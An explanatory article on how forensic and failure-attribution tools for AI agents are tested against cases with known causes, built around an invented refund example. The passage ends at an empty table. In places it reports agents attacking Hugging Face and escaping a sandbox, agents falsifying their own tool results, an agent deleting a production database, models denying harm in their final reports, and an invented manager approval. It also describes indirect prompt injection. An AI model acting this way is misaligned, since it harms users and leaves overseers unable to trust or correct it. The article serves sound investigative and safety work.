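# Testing forensic and detection tools for AI agents on cases with a known cause

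## What do forensic and detection tools for AI agents do?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps with little human input. It returns text, as a chatbot does, and also calls tools to search databases, edit files, send emails or pay out money. It then reads the results and chooses its next action. Companies use agents for customer service, software development and office work, and the agents sometimes fail or do harm.

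People use forensic and detection tools to find out what went wrong when an AI agent ran. A detection tool checks whether the record of a run contains a fault, while a forensic tool starts from a known incident and traces it back to its cause. How far to trust either tool depends on how well it performs on cases whose cause is known independently of the tool. A fair test has to start by defining exactly what the tool is supposed to establish.

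### The trace and the questions

These tools analyze traces. A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. The literature also uses "trajectory", "transcript" and "log" for much the same thing. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information in each step: the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes and what the environment returns. A run that repairs a software bug often exceeds 40 steps. The trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

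A pass or fail mark alone doesn't show how an agent failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, compare two coding agents that get the same mark, one that fails through a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code.

It can be hard to tell whether a run failed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies silent failures, in which the agent misses its goal but produces no error and ends the conversation politely. The agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and success depends on the final state of the database, which the conversation may not reveal.

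If the run did fail, the next step is to find where. In a system of several agents, a tool can name either the agent responsible or the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is less precise, because one agent may take many turns and a tool can therefore pick the wrong step but still get the agent right.

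A forensic tool can trace an agent's action to the input that caused it. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. An auditor gives AgentTracer a suspicious tool call, and it works backwards to identify the source of the instructions, the log entry through which they came in, and the chain of tool calls that followed.

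A root attribution is a statement that a particular step, agent or input caused the failure. Explaining why it caused the failure is a separate task, and many tools only give a label such as "tool error" or "hallucination".

### A refund that goes wrong

Suppose an online shop's agent handles a complaint in nine steps. The shop currently requires a manager's approval for refunds over 100 dollars.

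1. The agent reads a customer's complaint about a damaged 300-dollar order.
2. It looks up the order.
3. It searches the policy pages for the refund limit. The search returns an outdated page, which gives 250 dollars.
4. It checks how the customer paid.
5. It asks for a photograph of the damage and receives one.
6. It writes a plan and copies the 250-dollar limit into it.
7. It offers the customer 250 dollars, and the customer accepts.
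8. It pays out 250 dollars.
9. It closes the case with a friendly message.

The shop has overpaid by 150 dollars, and nothing has crashed. This case is invented, but Kirgis and colleagues report that log analysis has uncovered a similar real failure, in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

If the cause is defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, the right attribution is step 3. Had the search returned the current page, the agent would presumably have planned and paid 100 dollars. There are rival definitions of the cause, and the choice between them matters.

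A tool that names step 8 is wrong, but the mistake is easy to make because the damage first becomes visible there. An engineer who believes the tool will inspect the payment code, find nothing wrong and leave the outdated page in place for the next customer. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes more serious versions of this error, such as retraining a model when the operators needed to quarantine its poisoned memory. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), sorting a transcript by completion time can also make whichever worker finished last look responsible for a conflict it did not cause.

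A tool can also abstain, which means answering that the evidence does not support naming a cause. Suppose the shop's logs recorded the search at step 3 but not the page it returned. The 250 dollars could have come from the page, or the model could have made it up, and nobody could tell which from the trace, so abstaining would be correct. With the full trace, abstaining would be unhelpful, but it would probably still waste less of the engineer's time than sending them to the payment code.

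*Diviner* (2026), a paper on outages in large computing infrastructure, argues that root-cause tools need an explicit option to abstain, because the cause of some incidents is never definitively established and scoring by accuracy alone can reward guesses. Tools for agents rarely use such an option. In *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), the labelling procedure found no causal evidence in 15 of 100 test traces. Only one of the systems tested, a version of the coding agent Claude Code, abstained often, on 11 of those 15. *From Anomalies to Failures* deliberately leaves abstention out of its own tool so that the tool concentrates on traces with something to find. That seems defensible for a debugging aid, but much less so for a tool whose output goes into an incident report.

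The remaining error is a missed incident, where the tool reports no fault in the refund run. A tool can avoid every miss by flagging every run, so a tester also needs clean controls, which are runs with no fault. In this example, a clean control would be the same refund with the current page at step 3 and 100 dollars paid at step 8.

Naagarajan and Streif show what happens without such controls. They asked a language model with 24 billion parameters whether each of 660 runs had succeeded, and it called 99% of them failures. Because 596 of the runs had failed, a judge that calls nearly every run a failure is right about 90% of the time, but its verdicts give an operator almost no help in telling failed runs from successful ones. They then ranked the runs by the probability the model gave its verdict. The ranking scored 0.433 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run ranks as more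 suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, whereas random ranking would score about 0.5. They tested only one fairly small model with one prompt, and stronger judges may well do better.

### How the tools reach an answer

Many tools use detection rules, which are fixed patterns, checks or prompts for deciding whether a trace contains a given kind of fault. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) sorts attribution methods into pattern matching, reasoning by a language model, specially trained models and intervention in the run. These categories also fit detection methods reasonably well.

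Some tools detect failures with fixed rules. One version of the failure detector in *AgentHER* (2026), a method for reusing failed runs as training data, searches the trace for keywords belonging to six types of failure. Its severity score starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 for each keyword matched, up to a maximum of 1. Other rules flag the first tool call that returned an error, or phrases that show the agent giving up. Fixed rules take almost no compute, and anyone can inspect them. But rules that flag tool errors or giving up find nothing in the refund run, because no tool returned an error and the agent never gave up.

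**Language-model judges.** *AgentHER* also has a version in which a language model reads the whole trace and fills in a form with the failure type, its severity and an explanation. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) lists three ways for a judge to read a trace, taken from Who&When, an early benchmark for this task: all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly halving it to narrow down where the error is. A judge could catch the refund error if the policy page had a date and the trace included it. It could also choose step 8, for the same reason a hurried human would.

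**Trained classifiers.** These learn from examples. The builders of AgenTracer inserted faults into runs, replayed them to obtain labelled failures and trained a small model to locate the error. A related approach learns only from successful runs and treats distance from them as suspicious. The detector of Naagarajan and Streif works this way, on the language model's internal activations. For each step t it takes the vector of activations h_t just before the agent acts, and computes

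z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over trusted successful runs and d is the length of the vector. The largest z_t in a run is the run's score, and the operator sets the alarm at a level that, say, 10% of good runs would exceed. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.787. On failures without any tool error, which are the ones most like the refund run, it fell to 0.624. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually lacks.

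**Some tools re-run the agent.** DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point and lets the agent continue. REFLECT inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation and runs the agent again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step from the same model and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. In the refund example, an investigator would restore the state before the search, substitute the current policy page, and continue the run several times, because a language model's output varies randomly, to see how often the agent pays 100 dollars.

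Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the extra labour of re-running is needed because a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. The outdated limit appears at steps 3, 6, 7 and 8, and reading alone does not show which appearance mattered. However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing method that reports a measured check of whether the restored run behaves like the original. Re-running is also limited in practice because few shops will let an investigator repeat a real payment.

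### Too much to read: the Hugging Face incident

Nine steps are easy to read without any tool, but some investigations involve far more material. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another, plus about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading at an ordinary pace would need roughly fifty hours to read one million tokens.

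The investigators gave most of the reading to other AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They call these analysts "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They produced well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators could check closely.

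Most of the traces also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in some, agents had falsified the results of their own tool calls. An automated search found 96 such transcripts, and the investigators later found several it had missed. METR still judges that a similar investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help, which is hard to dispute. Investigators of large incidents will use these tools, so their error rates matter.

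### What an investigator can reconstruct

Even with unlimited time to read the records, an investigator would miss some of what shaped an agent's behaviour, because it is never saved to disk. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat services such as Telegram. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions, saved an image of the disk after each one and compared successive images to see which files had changed.

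Investigators could recover a great deal. The session transcript holds the user's messages, whatever reasoning the model provider released, and each tool call with its arguments and result. Deleting a session only renames the file. Separate records of scheduled jobs let an investigator identify actions that no user request preceded. A tool call that appears in the runtime logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody altered the transcript, but OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours.

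OpenClaw does not store the exact text that the model was given when it made a decision, and the memory and configuration files that fed into that text may have changed since. Often only a summary of the model's reasoning is available, because several providers withhold the full version, and the summary may leave out what actually influenced the answer. Repeating the request may not reproduce the same action either. Gruber and Hilgert held fixed every condition they could control, yet the same request for a reminder produced a scheduled job in one run and an edit to a standing task file in another. They conclude that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation.

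They therefore sort actions by origin into four classes: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent itself, and indeterminate. They do not count the indeterminate actions, and they studied only one version of one assistant on one operating system, so it is unknown how common such actions are in practice.

The findings of a forensic investigation also depend on what the investigator can access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that deployed the assistant has the logs, the model's provider has the weights and training data, and an outside regulator may see only inputs and outputs. The three can reach different conclusions about the same event, with different degrees of confidence.

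The refund run could easily fall into the indeterminate class. Suppose the agent's memory file had also contained the old 250-dollar limit, and an employee corrected the file by hand the next morning. OpenClaw's transcripts record only the edits the agent makes through its own tools, so they would not show the employee's correction. An investigator would see the outdated page at step 3 and the correct limit in the memory file, and would blame the search with more confidence than the evidence allows.

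## What counts as the true cause of an agent's failure?

Step 3 caused the bad refund under one definition of "cause", but a tool that identifies step 3 as the cause can be wrong under another definition.

### Four definitions and one refund

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark and the definition that picks out step 3. They define the decisive step as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

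In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead look for the first unrecoverable failure. Their annotators mark every failure in a run, then work backwards from the end to find the earliest one the agent does not recover from. The refund agent never recovered from the outdated page, so this procedure also leads to step 3. But the agent could have recovered by checking the limit again at any time before it paid. If "unrecoverable" means recovery was no longer possible, the answer is step 8, or step 7 if the customer's acceptance binds the shop.

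A third option is to compare the failed run with a successful one. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, defines the "bifurcation point" as the last state the two runs share before they diverge. The refund run and its clean control diverge at step 3. But if the only successful run available is one where the agent asked for the photograph before looking up the order, the runs diverge at step 2, over a difference that did no harm.

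The first visible symptom comes last, and Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, place it where the failing output goes out as final. In the refund run, that is the payment at step 8. They define the origin of the error as the earliest deviation that led to the failure. Across 95 failed runs, they found a median gap between origin and symptom of 0.67 of the run's length. In 37 of 88 Who&When runs, the origin came before the step that human annotators had labelled decisive. A language model did the paper's annotation, so some of those 37 may be misreadings.

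Two groups of human annotators also disagreed about the cause of failure. Barke and colleagues took 44 of their runs from Who&When, and their label matches the original in only 16. All 44 come from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In one run, the web agent could not open some documents at step 3, and Who&When labels that failure as the cause. The orchestrator then gave the job to the file agent, which tried to read a nonexistent file at step 33. Barke and colleagues chose step 33 because the system had recovered from the earlier problem. Ordinary disagreement between annotators probably explains some of the other mismatches.

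Some tools combine several definitions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a language model to find the single critical step. The prompt describes this step as the root cause, an error without which the run could have succeeded, the earliest of similar candidates, and an error that made recovery unlikely. In the refund run, step 3 fits most of that description, but step 8 best fits the part about recovery.

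### The decisive step on hard cases

Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step formally. Let τ be the trace of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Keep everything before step t, replace the mistake with a correct action, and call the resulting run τ′. Then

Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and 0 otherwise

C(τ) = {(i,t) : Δ(i,t) = 1}

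The decisive error is the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t.

Which step counts as decisive depends heavily on what happens after step t is corrected. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If every later action becomes correct, almost any correction rescues the run, and the decisive step is the first mistake, even if the agent repaired it by itself. *CausalFlow* (2026) instead re-executes the later steps from the corrected one, so the agent may go wrong again. The cases below also assume that the agent continues by itself after the correction.

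Suppose first that the agent's memory file also gave the old 250-dollar limit, and that the agent uses whichever limit is higher. Correcting only the search or only the memory file changes nothing, because the agent still gets the 250-dollar limit from the other. C(τ) is therefore empty, and the run has no decisive step even though it has two obvious faults.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) pairs it with preemption, where two routes could each have produced the outcome but only one operates. The refund run would be a case of preemption if the agent opened its memory file only when a search found nothing. If the outdated page were deleted, the agent would then use the memory file and still pay 250 dollars. Joseph Halpern's definition of an actual cause handles this by letting the investigator hold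 other facts as they actually were. With the memory file left unopened, as in the real run, deleting the page prevents the overpayment, so the page was a cause.

Under the same definition, the page and the memory file are jointly the cause, since either fault alone would have produced the failure. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for assigning responsibility in systems of several agents, gives each part of a cause a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before this part made the difference. The page and the memory file each get 1/2.

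Two faults can also cause harm only in combination. Suppose the payment tool asks for a manager's approval above 100 dollars, and at step 8 the agent enters an approval that nobody gave. Either the current policy page at step 3 or an honest answer to the payment tool at step 8 would have prevented the overpayment. Both mistakes therefore belong to C(τ), but the earliest-step rule selects only step 3, so the label omits the invented approval, which many shops would consider the more serious fault.

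On the scale in *AUDITA*, both mistakes get 1, because correcting either is enough. These grades are not shares, so they need not add up to 1. *Causal Agent Replay* computes shares using the Shapley value, which averages the difference a step makes over all combinations of the other steps. With this method, each of the two mistakes gets 1/2, and so would the page and the memory file. An engineer therefore can't tell from the shares alone whether one repair is enough or both are necessary.

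The cause is also harder to identify when the agent could have corrected an early mistake. If the outdated page carried an old date, the agent could have noticed it while writing the plan at step 6. Step 3 is still decisive, but an engineer might reasonably blame step 6, where the agent had the evidence and ignored it. Such missed chances seem to be common. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those no agent acted on it. *Causal Agent Replay* picks the latest step at which deciding again would still have rescued the run, rather than the earliest as Who&When does, and here that could well be step 6.

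Finally, the task may have been impossible. If the payment tool can only refund orders in full, nothing the agent does will produce a correct 100-dollar refund, and C(τ) is empty again. But whether a task is impossible depends on what counts as success. If passing the case to a manager counts, the agent had a correct option and didn't take it. In *DeFA* (2026), the language-model judge has to consider whether a correct alternative was feasible at each suspected step.

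Barke and colleagues have a category for requests that no available tool can fulfil, which includes 2 of their 29 customer-service runs and 3 of the 44 Magentic-One runs. Each of these runs still has a labelled critical step. In one, the orchestrator repeatedly told the web agent to take a snapshot from a YouTube video, which the web agent had no means of doing. The labelled critical step is step 5, and the labelled failing agent is the web agent. Someone who read only the step and the agent would look for a mistake that the web agent never made.

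### MP-Bench: allowing several answers

People can also disagree about what the agent should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) rejects the idea of a single root cause for this reason. Several sequences of actions can solve the same task, so the step that looks like the mistake depends on the sequence the analyst has in mind. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, another accepts starting with code, and the two blame different steps.

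Their benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps such differences. Of its 289 runs, 169 come from Magentic-One and average 33 steps, and 120 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and average 8. The researchers recruited three annotators on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Candidates had to explain in an interview what failure attribution involves and how they would approach it. They then annotated several test runs, which the researchers reviewed. The three who passed had from five to more than ten years of experience in AI, and together they spent about 346 hours on the work.

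The annotators worked independently and without guidance on what a correct strategy looks like. For every step, they recorded whether it was "failure-inducing" and, if so, why and what the agent should have done instead. The researchers then ranked the steps of each run by consensus rate, the fraction of annotators who had marked the step. A language model merged the written explanations.

All three annotators marked 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. I don't think all of this disagreement is about the cause, because annotators could mark as many steps as they liked. In the refund run, one might mark every step at which the 250-dollar limit appears (3, 6, 7 and 8) and another only step 3. They would differ on three of the four steps but still agree on where the problem began. With only three annotators, it is also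 hard to tell a different perspective from a mistake.

Once a benchmark allows several answers, it can't simply check whether the tool named the right step. In and colleagues run each model three times, combine its answers into a ranking, and compare that with the annotators' ranking using nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a measure that is common in research on search engines. In its simplest form, the step that the tool puts at rank r earns its consensus rate g_r, discounted by rank:

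DCG = Σ g_r / log₂(r + 1)

Dividing a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the best possible ranking gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose all three annotators marked step 3 of the refund run and one also marked step 6. The best ranking has a DCG of 1 + 0.33/1.58, or 1.21. A tool that ranks step 6 above step 3 has a DCG of 0.33 + 1/1.58, or 0.96, so its score is 0.80. If step 3 were the only label, the tool's top answer would be marked wrong.

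On the Magentic-One runs, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44 on its top five steps, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. These scores use a version of the measure that gives extra weight to high consensus. On the shorter runs, the corresponding scores were 0.79 and 0.31. Combining models from different developers raised the best scores to 0.50 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.82 on the shorter runs.

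According to In and colleagues, language models had looked poor at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. That may be partly true, but a ranking score and an exact-match rate measure different things. A fair comparison would require scoring the same answers both ways on the same runs.

A more serious weakness for forensic use is that the measure does not penalize wrong steps listed after the right ones. A tool that named steps 3 and 6, then three steps that did not contribute to the failure, would still score a perfect 1. Ranking by consensus can also rank the best answer too low. If two annotators marked only the payment and one traced it back to the outdated page, the payment would rank first.

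### One label or several?

Labelling a single step as the cause of each failure makes tools easy to score. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* defines step accuracy as the probability that the predicted step equals the labelled one, so two tools can be compared on the same runs with one number. A tool that blames a different step is scored as wrong. *DCFA* (2026) argues that the decisive error is also the most useful place to make a repair, whereas a list of every error leaves the engineer to work out which ones matter.

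But annotators often have to force a run into this format. The Who&When annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In 9 of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. In 7, some of them among those 9, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, though the uncertain runs may also have been harder.

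Language models also disagree about which step caused a failure. *ReCast* (2026) asked three of them to identify the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, two of three agreed on another 346, and people had to review the remaining 384. The finished benchmark has one label per run, so a tool that picks the same step as an outvoted model gets no credit.

An alternative is to define the cause as a set of steps. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as failure-contributing if it contains a hallucination, an erroneous tool call or a failure to handle a tool error, and if the error contributes to the failure and goes uncorrected. Correcting that step alone need not rescue the run, because errors often compound and annotators usually cannot check what would have happened. This definition handles overdetermination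 well. It works less well on the original refund run, where the fault was in the page the agent read. The agent invented nothing and every tool call was reasonable given what it had read, so the set of failure-contributing steps could be empty.

In some runs there may be no distinct faulty step to find. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, and measures how closely each follows the usual route to a solution. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable halfway through and differed only at the three-quarter mark. The paper concludes that failure is gradual, not the result of a single pivotal mistake. But averages over hundreds of runs would look much the same if a single mistake caused each failure but came at different times in different runs.

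A single label seems right for a run with only one fault, which is known. For failures collected from real use, I think a set of causes is safer, as long as the score also penalises tools for blaming steps that did not contribute to the failure. Grading each step's responsibility gives more information than a set, but it requires a causal model of the run, which few benchmarks have.

### What a benchmark must state

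A benchmark has to state which definition its annotators used, including what they assumed would happen after the correction and how they chose when several steps qualified. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a tool that returned step 8 in the refund run missed the cause or used another definition.

A label for the true cause also has to specify whether it refers to a step, an agent or an input. "Step 3", "the refund agent" and "the outdated policy page" can all be correct for the same run, but only the last identifies what the shop has to replace. Labels in Who&When always consist of an agent and a step, so they can't record causes outside the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the benchmark's raw traces and found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent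 had written. The benchmark attributes most of these failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. It can also be hard to decide which agent is to blame. In a run that Ma and colleagues describe, the orchestrator told the web agent to click a control that did not exist, and the web agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.

Finally, a benchmark should state whether "several causes" and "cannot be determined" are possible true answers. Without "cannot be determined", it would mark a tool wrong for correctly abstaining on the refund run with the missing policy page, and a tool that guessed step 3 would score higher.

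## How is a test case with a known cause built?

A tester can get cases with a known cause in four ways: planting a fault in a successful run, scripting an incident in a test environment, rebuilding a reported incident, or having people label failures that occurred naturally. The cause is most certain when the tester plants the fault or scripts the incident, but natural failures are the most similar to those the tool will be used on.

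### Planting a fault in a successful run

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) used planting to build *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. The procedure has six steps:

1. Take a run in which the agents solved their task.
2. Choose one step and one kind of error.
3. Replay everything before that step exactly as it happened.
4. Insert the error at the chosen step.
5. Let the agents continue from there.
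6. Keep the run only if it now fails.

The tasks come from 26 existing benchmarks and involve text, images and video. According to *ReCast*, there are 18 kinds of error, and the runs come from 15 agent frameworks (software for building agents). *CatchBench* (2026), which studies how early a failure can be caught, notes that each label gives the responsible agent, the decisive step and the kind of error.

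The testers start from a successful run and plant a mistake in it, so they don't have to imagine the run without the mistake, as annotators of ordinary failures do. They have observed both Z(τ′) = 0 for the original run and Z(τ) = 1 for the run with the planted mistake, so Δ(i,t) = 1 for the planted step. An earlier mistake is unlikely to have caused the failure, because the same earlier steps led to success in the original run.

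The label can still be wrong or incomplete. A language model's output varies, so the agents might sometimes have failed from that point even without the planted error. Measuring how often requires repeated runs without the error. The agents can also make other mistakes, such as the invented approval in the refund example, and a label for the planted step would omit them.

Planting errors also limits the test to tasks that the agents can solve and to errors on the testers' list. The runs also seem to be short. In *ReCast*'s experiments, a random guess hit the labelled step in about 26% of the text runs from *Who&When Pro*, compared with about 6% of the hand-crafted runs in *Who&When*. Random guesses can succeed that often only if many of the runs have few steps.

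Some benchmarks plant faults but have weaker safeguards to ensure that the fault caused the failure. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) changes the agent's prompt at one step to tell it to make an error, and labels that step decisive if the run fails. The paper uses this method to generate 1,200 failed runs for each of four combinations of a mathematics dataset and an agent system. The labelling rule does not by itself exclude runs that would have failed without the planted error, which is a real possibility with hard mathematics problems.

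The AgentErrata dataset, described in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), contains planted errors such as ignored instructions, loops and premature endings. A language model first judges whether a run suits the error to be planted in it. This check should prevent absurd cases, such as a misread photograph in a run without photographs, but it also makes the test depend partly on a model's judgement. *AgenTracer* also plants errors, and it labels failed runs by counterfactual replay, which means re-running them with one step changed.

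### Scripting an incident

A tester can also script the harmful actions, and the script then serves as the record of what happened. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) tested an AI investigator this way in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*. They set up a decoy on Amazon's cloud storage, with a tempting name and fake files such as "api_keys.txt". Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the decoy, so any access triggers the investigator, a language-model agent that queries the cloud's activity logs and writes an incident report. The intruder in these tests was a script rather than an AI agent, but the method also works for agents.

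The script ran ten scenarios. In some it only listed the files, and in others it downloaded one or several, tried to read a file without permission, or downloaded a file and then deleted it. In one scenario it waited twenty minutes between listing the files and downloading.

Manivannan and Alharthi took the ground truth from this driver script rather than from the logs. If the logs had omitted an action, ground truth based on them would have omitted it too, and an investigator with the same omission would still have received full marks. A script would also record a manual edit to the refund agent's memory file, which the agent's own transcript can omit.

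The investigator scored 9.5 out of 10. It lost half a point on the scenario with the long pause. The system closes a session after fifteen idle minutes, so it treated the listing and the download as two unrelated incidents. Manivannan and Alharthi could trace every claim in the ten reports to the evidence.

However, they built the system, designed the scenarios and scored the results themselves. They acknowledge this, and also that they did not compare the system with a baseline and tested only one service of one provider. Their table of settings has "FIXME" where the names of the two language models should be, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. The score is therefore weak evidence that the investigator works, although taking the correct answers from the script was sound. Because every scenario was an intrusion, the test could not measure the false-alarm rate.

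A script contains only what its author thought of, and this one ran in a clean account without the ordinary traffic of a company. When the failure has to come from an AI agent, a script can put the outdated policy page into the search results, but it can't make the agent rely on that page. If the script also dictates the agent's response, the trace no longer shows how a real agent fails.

### Rebuilding a reported incident

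Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, start from incidents that really happened. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to find public reports, check them and rebuild the incidents offline. The cause named in a report is only a claim, so nearly every rebuild comes with a matched control, a copy that should differ only in lacking the blamed hazard. For a given model, the effect of hazard H on harm h is

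effect = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where do(·) means that the experimenters set the condition themselves instead of merely observing it.

In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to the report, the cause was that development and the live site shared a database. In the rebuild, the agent has to fix a bug, and running the tests to check the fix wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The agents wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. But one model, GPT-5.6-luna, did no harm in any of 60 repeated sessions, so whether a rebuild produces failures can depend on the model.

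A program checks the final state of the environment, such as its files, database rows and sent mail, to determine whether harm occurred. The agents' own accounts are too unreliable for this. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 incidents and compared each with the most detailed source available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, while 2 contradicted their sources and 7 remained unconfirmed. Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible, meaning that an action chosen by the agent caused the harm and a rebuild would need no model training. They built 108 replications of 96 incidents.

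Two language models from different companies independently answered the same questions about every incident, including whether there was an attacker and why the agent's action did harm. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 depending on the question. They disagreed about 134 incidents, and a third model settled most of these. A human author then read 30 random incidents and agreed with the attacker and root-cause labels on all of them.

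A result of thirty out of thirty is still compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. The blind check gave a weaker result. The third model relabelled 72 incidents without seeing the existing labels and chose the same root cause in 55. Some of the 17 mismatches may be the third model's mistakes.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications. That figure includes 39 replications that caused harm only after the main runs, with older or weaker models or after changes to the rebuild. In the main runs, the difference between incident and control was statistically significant for 32 replications. Five of those 32 lack a control that differs only in the hazard. In two of the 32, which may overlap with those five, a malicious mail server copies every message, whatever the agent decides. That leaves a cautious tester with around 25 cases from the main runs in which the hazard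 clearly caused the agent's harmful action.

Even in a good replication, the reason for the harmful step may be unclear. Wang, Alam and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the first harmful step and had the same model choose again, five times with the context unchanged and five times under each of several single edits. One edit added a warning about the hazard, and another removed the request that had led to the step. In 118 sessions, at least one edit reduced the harm by at least half, and in 62 of those, several edits each did so separately. A label that names a single cause would be incomplete for those 62 sessions. In the other 90, no edit reduced the harm that much, so the experiment did not identify a cause.

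A rebuild also can't establish what happened inside the original company. Another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, and for only 6 of them did the two versions agree on whether the incident repeated. Twelve replications never produced the reported harm, mostly because the public reports omit the conversation and tool outputs that preceded it.

The rebuild of the Hugging Face attack covers only its beginning, in which agents with an impossible task started asking one another for help. Of 35 agents that lacked the key they needed, 11 posted on a message board when their configuration listed one. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of 70 agents posted on the board. The escape from the sandbox depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure, which an offline test cannot recreate.

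### Labelling natural failures

When failures occur naturally, human reviewers have to judge the cause. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a study of robots that move around and handle objects, gives its reviewers an unusually precise procedure. They mark every failed grasp, missed placement or unsuitable position as a candidate error. They then check the next three times the robot replans, and discard the error if the robot recovers then or later in the run. The primary failure is the earliest remaining error that prevents the robot from completing the task. Three reviewers applied this procedure independently to 30 failed episodes, and only four needed joint review. Agreement is probably harder to reach for software agents, because a false assumption in an agent's reasoning is harder to see than a physical error such as dropping a cup.

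Human labelling is slow, so hand-labelled sets are small. AgentErrorBench, which *CatchBench* describes as a set of failures annotated by experts, has 200 runs, while *Who&When Pro* has about 60 times as many.

Annotators also remove some failures before or after labeling. Yeh and colleagues left out runs that failed only because a search service kept timing out, since the faulty step was obvious and the agent was not to blame. *TRAJDEBUG* omits one of 50 runs on general-assistant tasks from its evaluation because that run's label for the critical error is empty. These decisions make sense when the aim is to compare methods for finding agents' mistakes. But a company that runs an agent will also have outages and failures that nobody can explain, and it needs to know how the tool handles them.

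Keeping such runs without a suitable label causes a different problem. In Who&When, Wang, Wen and colleagues found runs in which an agent was labeled as at fault for an answer that the surrounding software had issued.

### The refund run as a case file

The tester can turn the refund run into a planted case by starting from its clean control and changing only the search result. A complete case file would contain the following.

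| Field | Content |
|---|---|
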